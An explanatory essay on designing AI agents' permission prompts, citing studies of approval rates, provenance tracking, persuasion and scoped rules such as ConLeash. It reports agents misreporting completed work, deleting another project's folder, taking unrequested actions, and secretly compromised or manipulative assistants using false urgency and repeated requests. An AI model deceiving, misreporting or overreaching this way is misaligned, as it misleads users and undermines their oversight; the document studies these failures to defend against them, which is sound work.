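Suppose a bank's customer approves a payment of €1,400 to a hotel. The code for that payment stops working if the amount changes at all, even to a lower one, or if the money would go to another account. Under Article 4, the bank can accept each code only once. Article 5 also requires the bank to protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering throughout the process, because otherwise the screen could show one payment while the code approves another.

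The rule lets a payer approve a batch of payments together, in which case the code is specific to the total amount and the payees. This is a useful model for grouped prompts, but an agent's prompt for payments should also show the amount for each payee. As Article 5 is worded, the split between payees could change while the total and the payees stayed the same.

Banks don't have to ask for a code for every payment. For example, they may skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, within limits on the number of consecutive payments or their total value. The regulation thus separates when to ask from what an approval covers, as a permission system should.

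Dynamic linking protects only the amount and the payee, so a traveller can approve the right price to the right hotel and still get a room for the wrong week. Approval of an agent's tool call needs to cover every detail that would matter to the person, such as the dates of a booking or the attachments of an email. Dynamic linking also doesn't protect payers who see the true amount and payee but have been tricked into wanting to pay. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation has a separate category for these cases, "fraudulent authorised payment transactions".

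The planned regulation keeps dynamic linking. Article 85(8) of the text that the Council of the EU published in April 2026 requires authentication for online payment orders to link the transaction to a specific amount and payee. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament had not yet held its second reading when Berryman (2026) reported the vote a few days later in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before autumn 2028.

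### What you see is what you sign

Engineers who work on digital signatures have an older name for much the same idea, "what you see is what you sign". People in Estonia have used their national ID cards to create hundreds of millions of electronic signatures. But according to *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, a University of Tartu thesis, people who sign through a web browser can't check what they are signing. The website sends the card a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the document, and the card signs that. Nobody can read a document from its hash, so the signer has to trust the website to send the right hash. The thesis calls this blind signing and proposes two ways to let signers see the document.

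Displaying the document doesn't completely solve the problem. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that a signature applies to a string of bits, but people see only what a program displays from those bits. The display and the signing device must therefore first receive the same bits. For an agent, the prompt and the tool should both work from the same stored call.

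Lioy and colleagues also want the document to mean the same thing to the signer and to anyone who checks the signature later, on any device. They write this as F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc), where F_S turns the document into what the signer sees, F_V turns it into what the verifier sees, and ≡ stands for "has the same meaning as". The two versions needn't look the same. A blurry faxed order, for example, is still valid if it is complete and unambiguous.

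A permission prompt can fail this condition through something as ordinary as a date format. If it gives the arrival date as 03/04/2027, a traveller from New York will read 4 March and hotel staff in Barcelona will read 3 April. Writing out the month fixes this. The condition also applies to the log, because someone who reviews an approval a year later should be able to see what the person who gave it saw.

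### When every word is true

A prompt can meet both requirements and still mislead. In the invoice example, the user had allowed only summary totals, but report.csv contained the raw rows. Suppose the software takes the file name and recipient directly from the call, shows "Send report.csv to the auditor", and runs exactly that call once the user approves. The description is accurate and the call doesn't change after approval, but the user has still approved something they had ruled out, because the prompt didn't say that the file contained raw rows.

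Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that quotes the user's original restriction word for word at the top, then lists the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the buttons is a short statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The user can open the records behind each claim.

To make that statement, the software needs its own record of where every file came from, because it can't rely on the agent to report this. In this record, L(z) is the set of sources in the history of file z. If the agent writes z after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the software applies the rule L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ). The new file inherits the sources of every input, whether or not the agent used it. The rule is deliberately cautious so that a sensitive source never drops out of the record.

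The agent has to read the raw invoice rows to add them up, so "Built from raw invoice rows" would be true of the permitted file of totals as well as the forbidden file. A user who saw it on every request would soon learn to ignore it. The prompt therefore needs to show whether the agent copied the rows or added them up, and preferably what the finished file contains.

### A test of four designs

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published a study comparing their prompt with three simpler ones. The 80 participants, 20 per design, each decided on 12 requests from an agent handling email, documents or purchases. Half of the 960 requests broke the user's instructions. The first design gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details of the call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.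 The fourth, the new prompt, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the effect of approving.

| Design | Unsafe approvals | Legitimate approvals | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

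Unsafe approvals fell with each step, and most of the fall came from giving people more of the facts. The evidence that organising the facts helps is much weaker. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that this last step cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so it may have had no effect. The organised version seems at least no worse than the log, and people decided faster with it.

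The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and they judged invented requests, half of them harmful. A share that high would make most people suspicious. At work, harmful requests are rare and people pay less attention as prompts repeat, so all four designs would probably do worse. The ranking of the designs may well carry over to real use better than the percentages.

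The most detailed prompt also took people about 17 seconds longer than the short description and led them to refuse more legitimate requests. Over 1,000 prompts, the extra reading adds up to almost five hours. If only 2 of those 1,000 requests were dangerous, then at the study's rates, people shown the detailed prompt would refuse about 0.6 more of the dangerous requests and about 59 more of the harmless ones. For the office manager's six prompts, the extra reading takes less than two minutes. A detailed prompt therefore makes sense only after the software has cut the number of requests.

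Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. That design did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. With each, people approved 7 of 30 such requests. A single sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others, and Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain as a diagram or a list of steps.

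They also tested what happens if the software automatically blocks a call whenever its records show a violation or are incomplete. In 120 runs that contained an attack, one agent carried out 52 forbidden actions without this block and 6 with it. The legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. With a second agent, forbidden actions fell from 58 to 7. The software recognised 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it could compare the action with the user's instructions, but only 30 when it couldn't. Where the software can establish that a call breaks an instruction, it should block the call and explain why, while a prompt is more useful when the records leave room for doubt.

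### Commands and their effects

Many prompts for programming agents show a command and leave the user to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies such prompts as a cause in 31 of its 290 reports. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word with another in a small file. The prompt displayed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user only needed to see the file's name, the old word and the new one.

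That long command was harmless, but the short command that starts a setup script can do serious damage. Showing the short command in larger type or translating it into plain English wouldn't help, because its effect depends on the script's contents, which the command doesn't include.

The software can often find out what a command does by running it without making the result permanent. YoloFS, a file system built for agents, holds an agent's changes in a separate area and leaves the real files untouched. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and can decide whether to keep the result without having to predict the effects. The agent can inspect the changes too. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job, but the user could still reject it because it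 remained in the separate area. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

This works only for changes that the software can hold back. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS stops the agent before it opens a sensitive file and asks the user about that file by name. An email or a payment can't be held back once it has gone out, so the prompt has to describe its effect in advance.

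### A weak prompt and its rewrite

Here is a weak prompt for the invoice example, in a style that many products use:

> **Your assistant needs permission**
>
> I've finished reconciling the invoices! Can I send report.csv to the auditor so we can wrap this up?
>
> Buttons: **Allow**, **Always allow**, **Not now**

The rewrite is for software that can trace the file but can't determine whether the contents count as "summary totals". The names and numbers are invented.

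> **Email a file to someone outside the company?**
>
> **To:** Dana Ortiz, external auditor
>
> **Attachment:** report.csv, 412 rows with supplier names, invoice numbers and amounts
>
> **Message, written by the agent:** "The reconciled invoices are attached."
>
> **Your instruction at 9:05:** "Send the auditor summary totals only."
>
> **Where the file came from:** the agent copied all 412 rows from the raw invoices at 10:42 (see steps)
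>
> **If you send it:** the auditor will receive every row, and you can't recall the email
>
> Buttons: **Don't send**, **Send this email once**

*The heading* includes the action and a warning that the file will leave the company. People learn to skip a heading like "Your assistant needs permission" because it could appear above any request.

The software fills in the *To* line from the call and looks up the auditor's name. The recipient is correct here, so another line has to show the problem.

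*Attachment* gives the file's name, which the agent chose, followed by the row count and column headings, which the software read from the file itself. A user who expected a few totals may hesitate on seeing "412 rows".

The prompt includes *Message* because the auditor will read it and the approval covers it. The label shows who wrote it. The weak prompt consisted almost entirely of the agent's words, and its cheerful "wrap this up" gave the user a reason to agree before they had any facts.

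*Your instruction* shows exactly what the user typed and when. After an hour and a half of other work, the user may not remember the restriction, and the agent's paraphrase could omit the word "only".

The *Where the file came from* line uses the word "copied" to distinguish this file from a real summary of the same invoices. The link opens the recorded steps. If the records had a gap, the line should read "The software couldn't trace this file".

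The *If you send it* line gives the effect in one sentence, next to the buttons. It doesn't label the email a violation, because the user may have changed their mind about the totals since 9:05, and only they know whether they have.

*The buttons* describe what each choice does. "Send this email once" covers this message and this version of the file, and the approval lapses if either changes. "Not now" suggested that the agent would ask again, whereas "Don't send" is a refusal that the software can enforce.

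The new prompt is about 85 words long and takes about 20 seconds to read. That would be far too long for a calendar entry, but it is reasonable for a file of supplier data that nobody can get back.

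## When the agent argues for its own request

In the rewritten invoice prompt, the agent wrote only the text of the email. Most agents can also give a reason for the request, describe the work so far and answer the person's doubts, and people find it hard to be sceptical of these messages.

### Why people doubt their own assistant less

Most people have learned to suspect fraud when a stranger emails to ask for a payment, but an assistant's request arrives in the middle of a job they gave it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the person's question changes from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" For a traveller who wants a Barcelona trip booked, approving the request brings the booking closer, while refusing means more work.

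The request also fits the task, since the agent knows the dates and the budget. And it comes with fluent reasons, which people tend to read as evidence that the agent has done the checking. The traveller can't tell from the screen whether "I compared eleven hotels and this is the best value" followed a careful search, or whether the model produced it because recommendations usually contain a sentence like it.

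### 303 people with compromised assistants

Li, Dai and colleagues recruited 303 people online, most of them graduates who often used language models. Each did three of nine tasks with an assistant that the researchers had secretly compromised. Five were everyday tasks: writing a cover letter, researching a question on the web, booking an appointment and a flight, answering email and choosing a ride. The other four were choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, assessing a programmer's code and picking a software package. In the ride task, for example, the assistant overstated one company's fare so that its rival looked cheaper.

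Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the assistant's output had seemed unusual or questionable. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", though some of them may have been worried about something other than the deception. 2.7% could go on to describe what was wrong.

The paper presents both figures as percentages of participants, but its tables are consistent with percentages of tasks, or about 47 and 15 out of 549. Of the 303 participants, including those who saw stronger warnings, 85 (28%) noticed something at least once in three tasks. That is less alarming than 8.6%, but nearly three quarters still noticed nothing.

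Participants judged their own alertness poorly. Before the tasks, about three quarters said they often checked an AI's output, and those who were confident they would spot problems did no better than the rest. Participants rated the medical task as the most serious, but they noticed something wrong in only 7.3% of attempts at it.

Technical experts did slightly worse than other people, noticing something in 6.8% of tasks compared with 9.6%. They noticed nothing in the task of picking a software package. Li, Dai and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the work and trust the process behind it without checking. The overall gap is small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude that expertise didn't protect people. Technical skill likewise didn't make people more careful with browser warnings.

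The other two groups saw stronger warnings. With a reminder beside every reply, people noticed something in 20% of tasks. With an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious, they noticed something in 25% and correctly identified the deception in about 17%. The alert helped most where checking was easy. In the web research task, it raised the share who noticed something from about 10% to 50%. In the ride task, the share rose only from 8% to 15% because checking the fares took more work.

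These comparisons have weaknesses. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people in one passage and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another, so it is unclear how comparable the groups were. No participant worked with an honest assistant, so the study didn't measure how often people would have found something odd in sound work. A real product would also have to detect a suspicious output before it could show the alert. The warnings sometimes backfired too. People who saw the stronger ones and still missed the deception often trusted the assistant more afterward, and one said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

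### Inaccurate accounts without an attacker

A larger collection of complaints contains false accounts like those in the reports of agents misusing files. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about agents for cases where an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. It found 6,623 such failures, and in 17.3% of them the agent had given an inaccurate account of its actions, its tools, its sources or the state of the files. The most common inaccuracy was a claim to have done something the agent hadn't done. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

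That 17.3% is a share of complaints, mostly from programming forums, and doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate the failures. The failures users rated most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice, including false reports of completed work. The researchers recommend showing users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots, so that they don't have to rely on the agent's report.

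An agent's request for approval often depends on something it reported earlier. "The backup is finished, so can I delete the old files?" is a reasonable request if the backup exists. The software should check that it does before showing the prompt. If it can't check, it should mark the claim as unverified in the prompt.

### How persuasive language models are

Several recent experiments have measured how much a language model can sway people when told to argue for something. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with a model. In one of the four experiments, the last discussion was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. After a conversation,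 42% of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% when the model gave only a one-line recommendation.

The model's record made a difference only if students learned the right answer after each question. With that feedback, a model that had been right four times in a row persuaded 67% of students to drop their correct answer, while one that had been wrong four times persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students' trust in the model started high and fell only when they saw it make mistakes.

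Like the students without feedback, people who approve an agent's requests usually don't find out how good their decisions were. A traveller who accepts the first hotel may never hear about the better one, so a long run of approvals doesn't show that the agent's reasons were good. Software can supply some of this feedback by comparing what the agent claimed with what happened. If the agent described a booking as refundable and the confirmation says otherwise, the software should tell the traveller before the next request.

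Models also compare well with human persuaders. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people followed a model's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65%. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that donation appeals by a language model outperformed appeals by people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a trial with 12,988 participants in which chatbots moved political opinions by 0.203 points on the study's scale, while a human advocate moved them by 0.135. But the advocate appeared in a video of a minute or less, so the chatbots' ability to reply may explain some of the difference.

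Unlike an ordinary agent asking to book a hotel, all these models had instructions to persuade. The results show what a model can do and how little protection people have if an attacker, or a company with something to sell, gives an agent that goal.

### When explanations help

Even if fluent reasons can mislead people, better reasons might help them decide. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong, with and without an explanation. They call following wrong advice over-reliance.

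Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to judge book and beer reviews or answer questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but they did no better when it explained its answers than when it only showed how confident it was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

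In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and replace it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient and explained its suggestion, people followed it 64% of the time. Three other designs made people think first by having them give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click to see the advice. With these designs, people followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time. People with no AI still did better, finding the right ingredient in 49% of the same pictures, compared with 27% in the designs that made people think and 8% with plain explanations.

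People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Across all the pictures, including those where the AI was right, making people think first didn't improve accuracy. It may still be worthwhile for a large payment, where a wrong approval does much more harm than a needless refusal.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions. People had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. The highlighting made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were slow to solve by hand. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were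 easier to follow and when people were paid more for correct answers.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. An explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking take much less effort than doing the task. That accounts for most of the earlier results, since following an argument about a test question takes about as much thought as answering the question. It also fits an exception in Bansal and colleagues' data. Explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was wrong about the book reviews, where most people could see its mistakes for themselves.

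For example, suppose one hotel request in fifty is a mistake that costs the traveller $200, and checking always catches it. Each check is then worth $4 on average. Few people would spend twenty minutes repeating the agent's search for $4, but many would spend ten seconds reading a list of the hotels it found, with their prices. If the agent writes only "I compared eleven hotels", without a link to that list, the traveller has to repeat the search to check the request.

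Errors were unusually easy to catch in the mazes because the highlighted path always showed them. An agent's reasons can be wrong without any such sign, so the information people use to check a request has to come from the software's records.

### Informing and pressing

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people facts and sound reasons and lets them weigh these, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning. The team, at Google DeepMind, looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

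More than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India took part in the study, most of them talking to a model with a hidden aim, such as winning support for a policy. When the model had instructions to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained at least one manipulative cue. When it had only the aim and an instruction not to deceive, 8.8% did. An agent with a task to finish also has an aim, though a less adversarial one, so a builder shouldn't assume it will never pressure the user to approve a request.

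More cues didn't consistently mean more success. In the policy conversations, the model changed minds about as well whether or not it was told to manipulate, and either way it did better than one-sided information cards. A filter for pushy language would therefore miss much of a model's influence. Users can miss manipulation too. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which they mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviour for ordinary help.

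In permission prompts, three kinds of pressing matter most.

*Invented urgency* leaves people less time to check. If the travel service reported "only one room left", the agent should tell the traveller. If the agent made it up, it is a lie likely to affect the decision, which can void consent. The wording may be identical in both cases, so the software has to check where the claim came from.

In *repeated requests after a refusal*, the agent treats "no" as a delay. If the traveller turns down a hotel at $1,400, repeating that it is the best choice tells them nothing new, but reporting that the price has dropped to $1,150 does. The agent can also reasonably ask once what was wrong with the hotel, because the answer helps it find a different one.

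An agent can mislead people by omitting alternatives, even when everything it says is true. It may recommend a $1,400 hotel as "within budget" without mentioning a similar one at $1,100 from the same search. Bansal and colleagues tried a design that also showed the case for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve. Seeing an alternative seems to make people less ready to agree, but they still need a way to judge which option is better.

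### Rules that software can enforce

Asking an agent not to press is only another instruction in its input. The software that displays the prompt can enforce these rules itself:

1. *Label the agent's reasons and keep them short.* They go below the facts, in a field with a fixed length, under a heading such as "The agent's reason (not checked)". *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of agents that advocate an outcome, recommends that the interface show what the agent is promoting and whose objective it serves. If the travel company earns a commission on the hotel, the prompt should mention it.

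2. *Take deadlines and scarcity only from records.* The prompt can state "The travel service reported one room left at 19:20" if the software holds that reply. The agent's reason shouldn't include any claim about time or stock that the software can't match to a record.

3. *Make a refusal final unless something relevant changes.* The software compares the effect of a new request with what the person refused, so that a different tool or new wording doesn't count as a change. A lower price or different dates can justify one more prompt, which should begin with the difference: "You refused this hotel at $1,400. It now costs $1,150." After a second refusal, only the person can reopen the matter.

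4. *Show an alternative when the agent has made a choice.* The software can take the cheapest option that meets the person's stated requirements from the agent's own search results, and link to the rest. If the agent searched only once or looked at only one hotel, the prompt should show that too.

5. *For a few serious decisions, hold the reasons back.* The person sees the facts and chooses first, then can open the agent's reason and change their mind.

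The second rule is the hardest to enforce because agents can express urgency in so many ways. Another model can check for it, as one did in the DeepMind study, but it will miss some cases. Keeping the field for the agent's reason short limits what gets through, and when the software can't tell whether a reason expresses urgency, it is safer to leave the reason out.

A company should test these rules by showing users the same seeded requests with and without the agent's reasons. If the reasons raise the unsafe approval rate, they are harmful, even if people like them. Asking users which version they prefer would probably favour the wrong one, as Buçinca and colleagues' ratings suggest. A company also should not tune an agent's explanations to win more approvals, because that rewards persuasive wording whether or not it is true.

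### Would people know less without the reasons?

One objection is that an agent often knows something useful. It may have picked a more expensive hotel because the traveller mentioned a bad knee and the cheaper one has no lift. A strange-looking command may be the standard way to fix a fault. Without the reason, a careful person might refuse a good request, and a less careful one would approve it knowing even less.

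The objection is right about reasons of this kind, and the rules allow them. Most can also be stated as facts that the person can check. The prompt can quote the traveller's message about the knee and link to the hotel's page about its lift. The person can confirm both in seconds, and they are better information than the agent's assurance. The rules mainly remove praise, reassurance and claims that nobody can verify.

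Some reasons are matters of judgement, such as "this neighbourhood is livelier in the evening". The traveller may want to hear them, and the label shows whose opinion they are. How well the traveller can judge them depends on what he or she already knows. When students in Jones and colleagues' study were unsure of an answer, the model persuaded them of false answers about as easily as true ones. When they were confident and hadn't yet seen how reliable the model was, it persuaded them of true answers 84% of the time and false ones 57% of the time. The agent's reasons are therefore least safe for people who have no other way to judge the request, and they need the checkable facts most.

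## How far one approval should reach

Even a well-designed prompt covers only one action. People who answer dozens of prompts a day want some of their answers to be permanent, and most agents offer an "always allow" option for this.

### What "always allow" gives away

Pressing the button approves many actions when the user was asked about only one. In the sales-folder example from Li and colleagues, the rule named only the search tool, so it covered `/home/` as well as `/project/sales/`. Some products apply such a rule only while the agent is working in one project, but the tool can still search anywhere. If the tool can also delete files, the rule covers deletion too.

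Few people seem to expect this. Li and colleagues described four cases of this kind to 16 people. Most of the participants had not foreseen them, and the median rating of concern was 5 out of 5 for every case.

Standing rules are still common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is hardly narrower because the agent can write any program. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone with a rule has one with almost no limits; in the second, about half do, which is still roughly a quarter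 of all active users.

62% of users had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips prompts. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

How much a rule allows depends partly on the options in the prompt. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists three widths: one exact command, any command that begins the same way, or the whole tool. The exact command is safest but produces the most prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user who approves `npm test` can choose not to be asked again about `npm test *`, where the star stands for any further text. Claude Code offers this choice only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. For a tool connected through the Model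 Context Protocol, an allow rule covers every use of the tool, so a user can't use one to limit a mail tool to one recipient. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends treating "always allow" as "allow once" on a phone, where people can't read what the rule covers.

### How ConLeash limits a rule

ConLeash, the system that Li and colleagues built, saves a boundary instead of a tool's name. It sits between the agent and its tools and handles each call in four steps:

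1. It describes the call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call does (read, write, delete or run a program).
2. It checks the call against the user's prohibitions, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". A call that breaks one can't run, whatever else the user has allowed.
3. It compares the call with the boundaries the user has already approved. If the call lies within one of them on all four counts, it runs without a prompt.
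4. Otherwise it asks the user and offers rules of different widths, such as this file or this folder. The user's choice becomes a new boundary.

In symbols, a call is φ = ⟨l_i, l_o, τ, E⟩, where l_i is the source, l_o the destination, τ the set of sensitivity labels and E the set of effects. If φ′ is an approved boundary and ⊑ means "lies within", then

φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if l_i ⊑ l_i′, l_o ⊑ l_o′, τ ⊆ τ′ and E ⊆ E′.

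An exact file is a narrower place than a folder, which is narrower than a computer, and the internal network is narrower than the public internet. The agent's working memory is a separate place. A call may have only the labels and effects that the boundary also has.

Suppose the user allows searches of the sales folder, which sets the boundary φ′ = ⟨folder, memory, {ordinary}, {read}⟩. A search of one price list in that folder is classified as ⟨exact file, memory, {ordinary}, {read}⟩. It passes because a file lies within a folder and the other three parts match. A search of `/home/` is classified as ⟨computer, memory, {ordinary}, {read}⟩. It fails on the first part because a whole computer doesn't lie within a folder, so the user gets a prompt. Deleting the price list would fail on the fourth part, since {delete} is not a subset of {read}.

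"Folder" doesn't identify which folder, so ConLeash can add a path such as `/project/sales/*` to the boundary. Sensitivity labels also follow the data, so if the agent compresses a sensitive file, the archive is labeled sensitive too, and a ban on sending such data outside still applies to it.

The ordering places the internal network within the public internet, so permission to write to any public site also covers a company's own servers. That makes sense for leaks, since data is safer on an internal server than on a public one, but a mistaken change may do more harm there.

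### What the ConLeash tests show

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, and it made the right decision on 98.2% of the 3,538 steps. It caught all 1,440 calls that went beyond an approved boundary and 341 of the 356 that broke a prohibition. But a language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers worked out the correct answers from ConLeash's four-part definition. The test therefore shows that ConLeash applies its definition consistently, but not whether that definition matches what users mean by "allow".

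The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies and counted 291 crossings. ConLeash caught 278, Claude Code's auto mode caught 6, and rules for whole tools caught none. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation. The comparison shows that checking for danger catches different actions than checking against what the user has agreed to, so a product can use both. It doesn't show that auto mode is unsafe, since auto mode mainly looks for dangerous actions and many crossings may do no harm.

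ConLeash still relies on a language model to describe each call. Describing a call took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 8 milliseconds for the check itself, though storing earlier descriptions could remove most of the delay. If the model describes a call wrongly, the check still works reliably, but it evaluates the wrong description.

In the user study, each of 16 people worked through three recorded tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. In three more tasks, they wrote their own prohibitions, and ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48. The failures came from vague wording such as "don't touch my photos". Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

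The study is too small to show much. Even with a random sample, 15 out of 16 would be compatible with a true preference of about 70% to almost 100%. This sample wasn't random, since participants came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. One of the researchers also sat in on every session by video. The study is encouraging evidence that people will use narrow rules when a prompt offers them. But it measured the permissions people gave, and a narrow rule protects them only if they then refuse the bad requests that fall outside it.

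### An experiment with rules written in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) examined how people handle those requests. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to a trip to the airport. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

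Participants used one of three designs. In the first, 34 people each allowed or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed 8 actions and left the other 10, including all the overreach, for each of 44 people to decide. In the third, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The software applied those rules during the day and automatically ran five actions outside the categories.

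The people who wrote rules had the least protection. The rule-writing design blocked 97 of 245 overreaching actions (39.6%), compared with 59.6% for case-by-case approval and 53.9% for the model. After adjustment, the gap with case-by-case approval was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the model was 14.5 points but was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

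The rules themselves let few overreaching actions through, because most of them left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, a person approved 133 and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The table shows the share of prompts that people approved for each overreaching action.

| Overreaching action | Asked about every action | Asked when the model referred it | Asked under their own "ask" rule |
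|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

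The last column makes the comparison look slightly stronger than it is, because it leaves out anyone who had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. When everyone is counted, 60% of the overreach still ran in the rule-writing design, compared with 40% under case-by-case approval. The result also holds without the airport call, which most people plainly didn't mind. The approval rates are then 32%, 40% and 61%.

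Some participants approved actions like ones they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about actions similar to those in the prompts. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later got a prompt for the matching action under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Participants felt equally in control in all three designs.

*Later recruitment complicates the comparison.* The software first assigned people to the designs at random, but recruitment then continued for the rule-writing design alone, to bring its numbers closer to the others. The later recruits didn't create the effect, because rule-writing had already blocked 25.0 points less overreach than case-by-case approval in the original sample of 94, though only 16 of those people had written rules. If each design had been equally likely, a split as uneven as 34, 44 and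 16 would happen by chance less than once in 500 times. More people may have given up on the rule-writing design because of its extra step, and those who stayed may have differed from the people in the other groups.

The study also covered a single simulated day, with no real money or messages at stake. Yan decided what counted as overreach, but someone who was glad of the $12 insurance was not harmed by approving it. The result is therefore good evidence that an "ask" rule protects people less than it appears to, but weaker evidence of how much harm follows.

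### Why writing a rule might lower vigilance

Yan's experiment can't show why rule-writers approved more, so what follows is conjecture. The number of prompts is an unlikely cause, because rule-writers saw 10.9 on average, about the same as in the model's design and far fewer than the 18 in the case-by-case design.

People who have set up a protection may feel that they no longer need to be careful. They may also think a request has already passed a check because it arrives after a rule has run, even though "ask me first" means that nobody has decided yet. Something similar may have happened in the study of compromised assistants, where some people trusted the assistant more after seeing warnings about it. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same prompts and telling half of them that a rule they wrote had produced each one.

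Until someone runs that experiment, a simple precaution is to put "You haven't approved this yet" on any prompt that comes from an "ask" rule. Yan suggests showing people, as they choose a rule, which actions would trigger prompts. Narrower rules may help more. In Yan's design, "never" for all spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. ConLeash's users made their decision when a real request came up, and could allow only the folder or recipient it involved.

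Software can also use repeated approvals to suggest a narrow rule, such as always allowing messages to one colleague. The user has to confirm the rule, ideally at a quiet moment, because they may have given the earlier approvals out of fatigue.

### When an approval should end

Even a narrow rule can stay in force after it is no longer needed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for withdrawing them or letting them expire. In Claude Code, permission to edit files ends with the session, while Anthropic describes "don't ask again" for a shell command as permanent for that project. ConLeash can't express a rule such as "allow for today".

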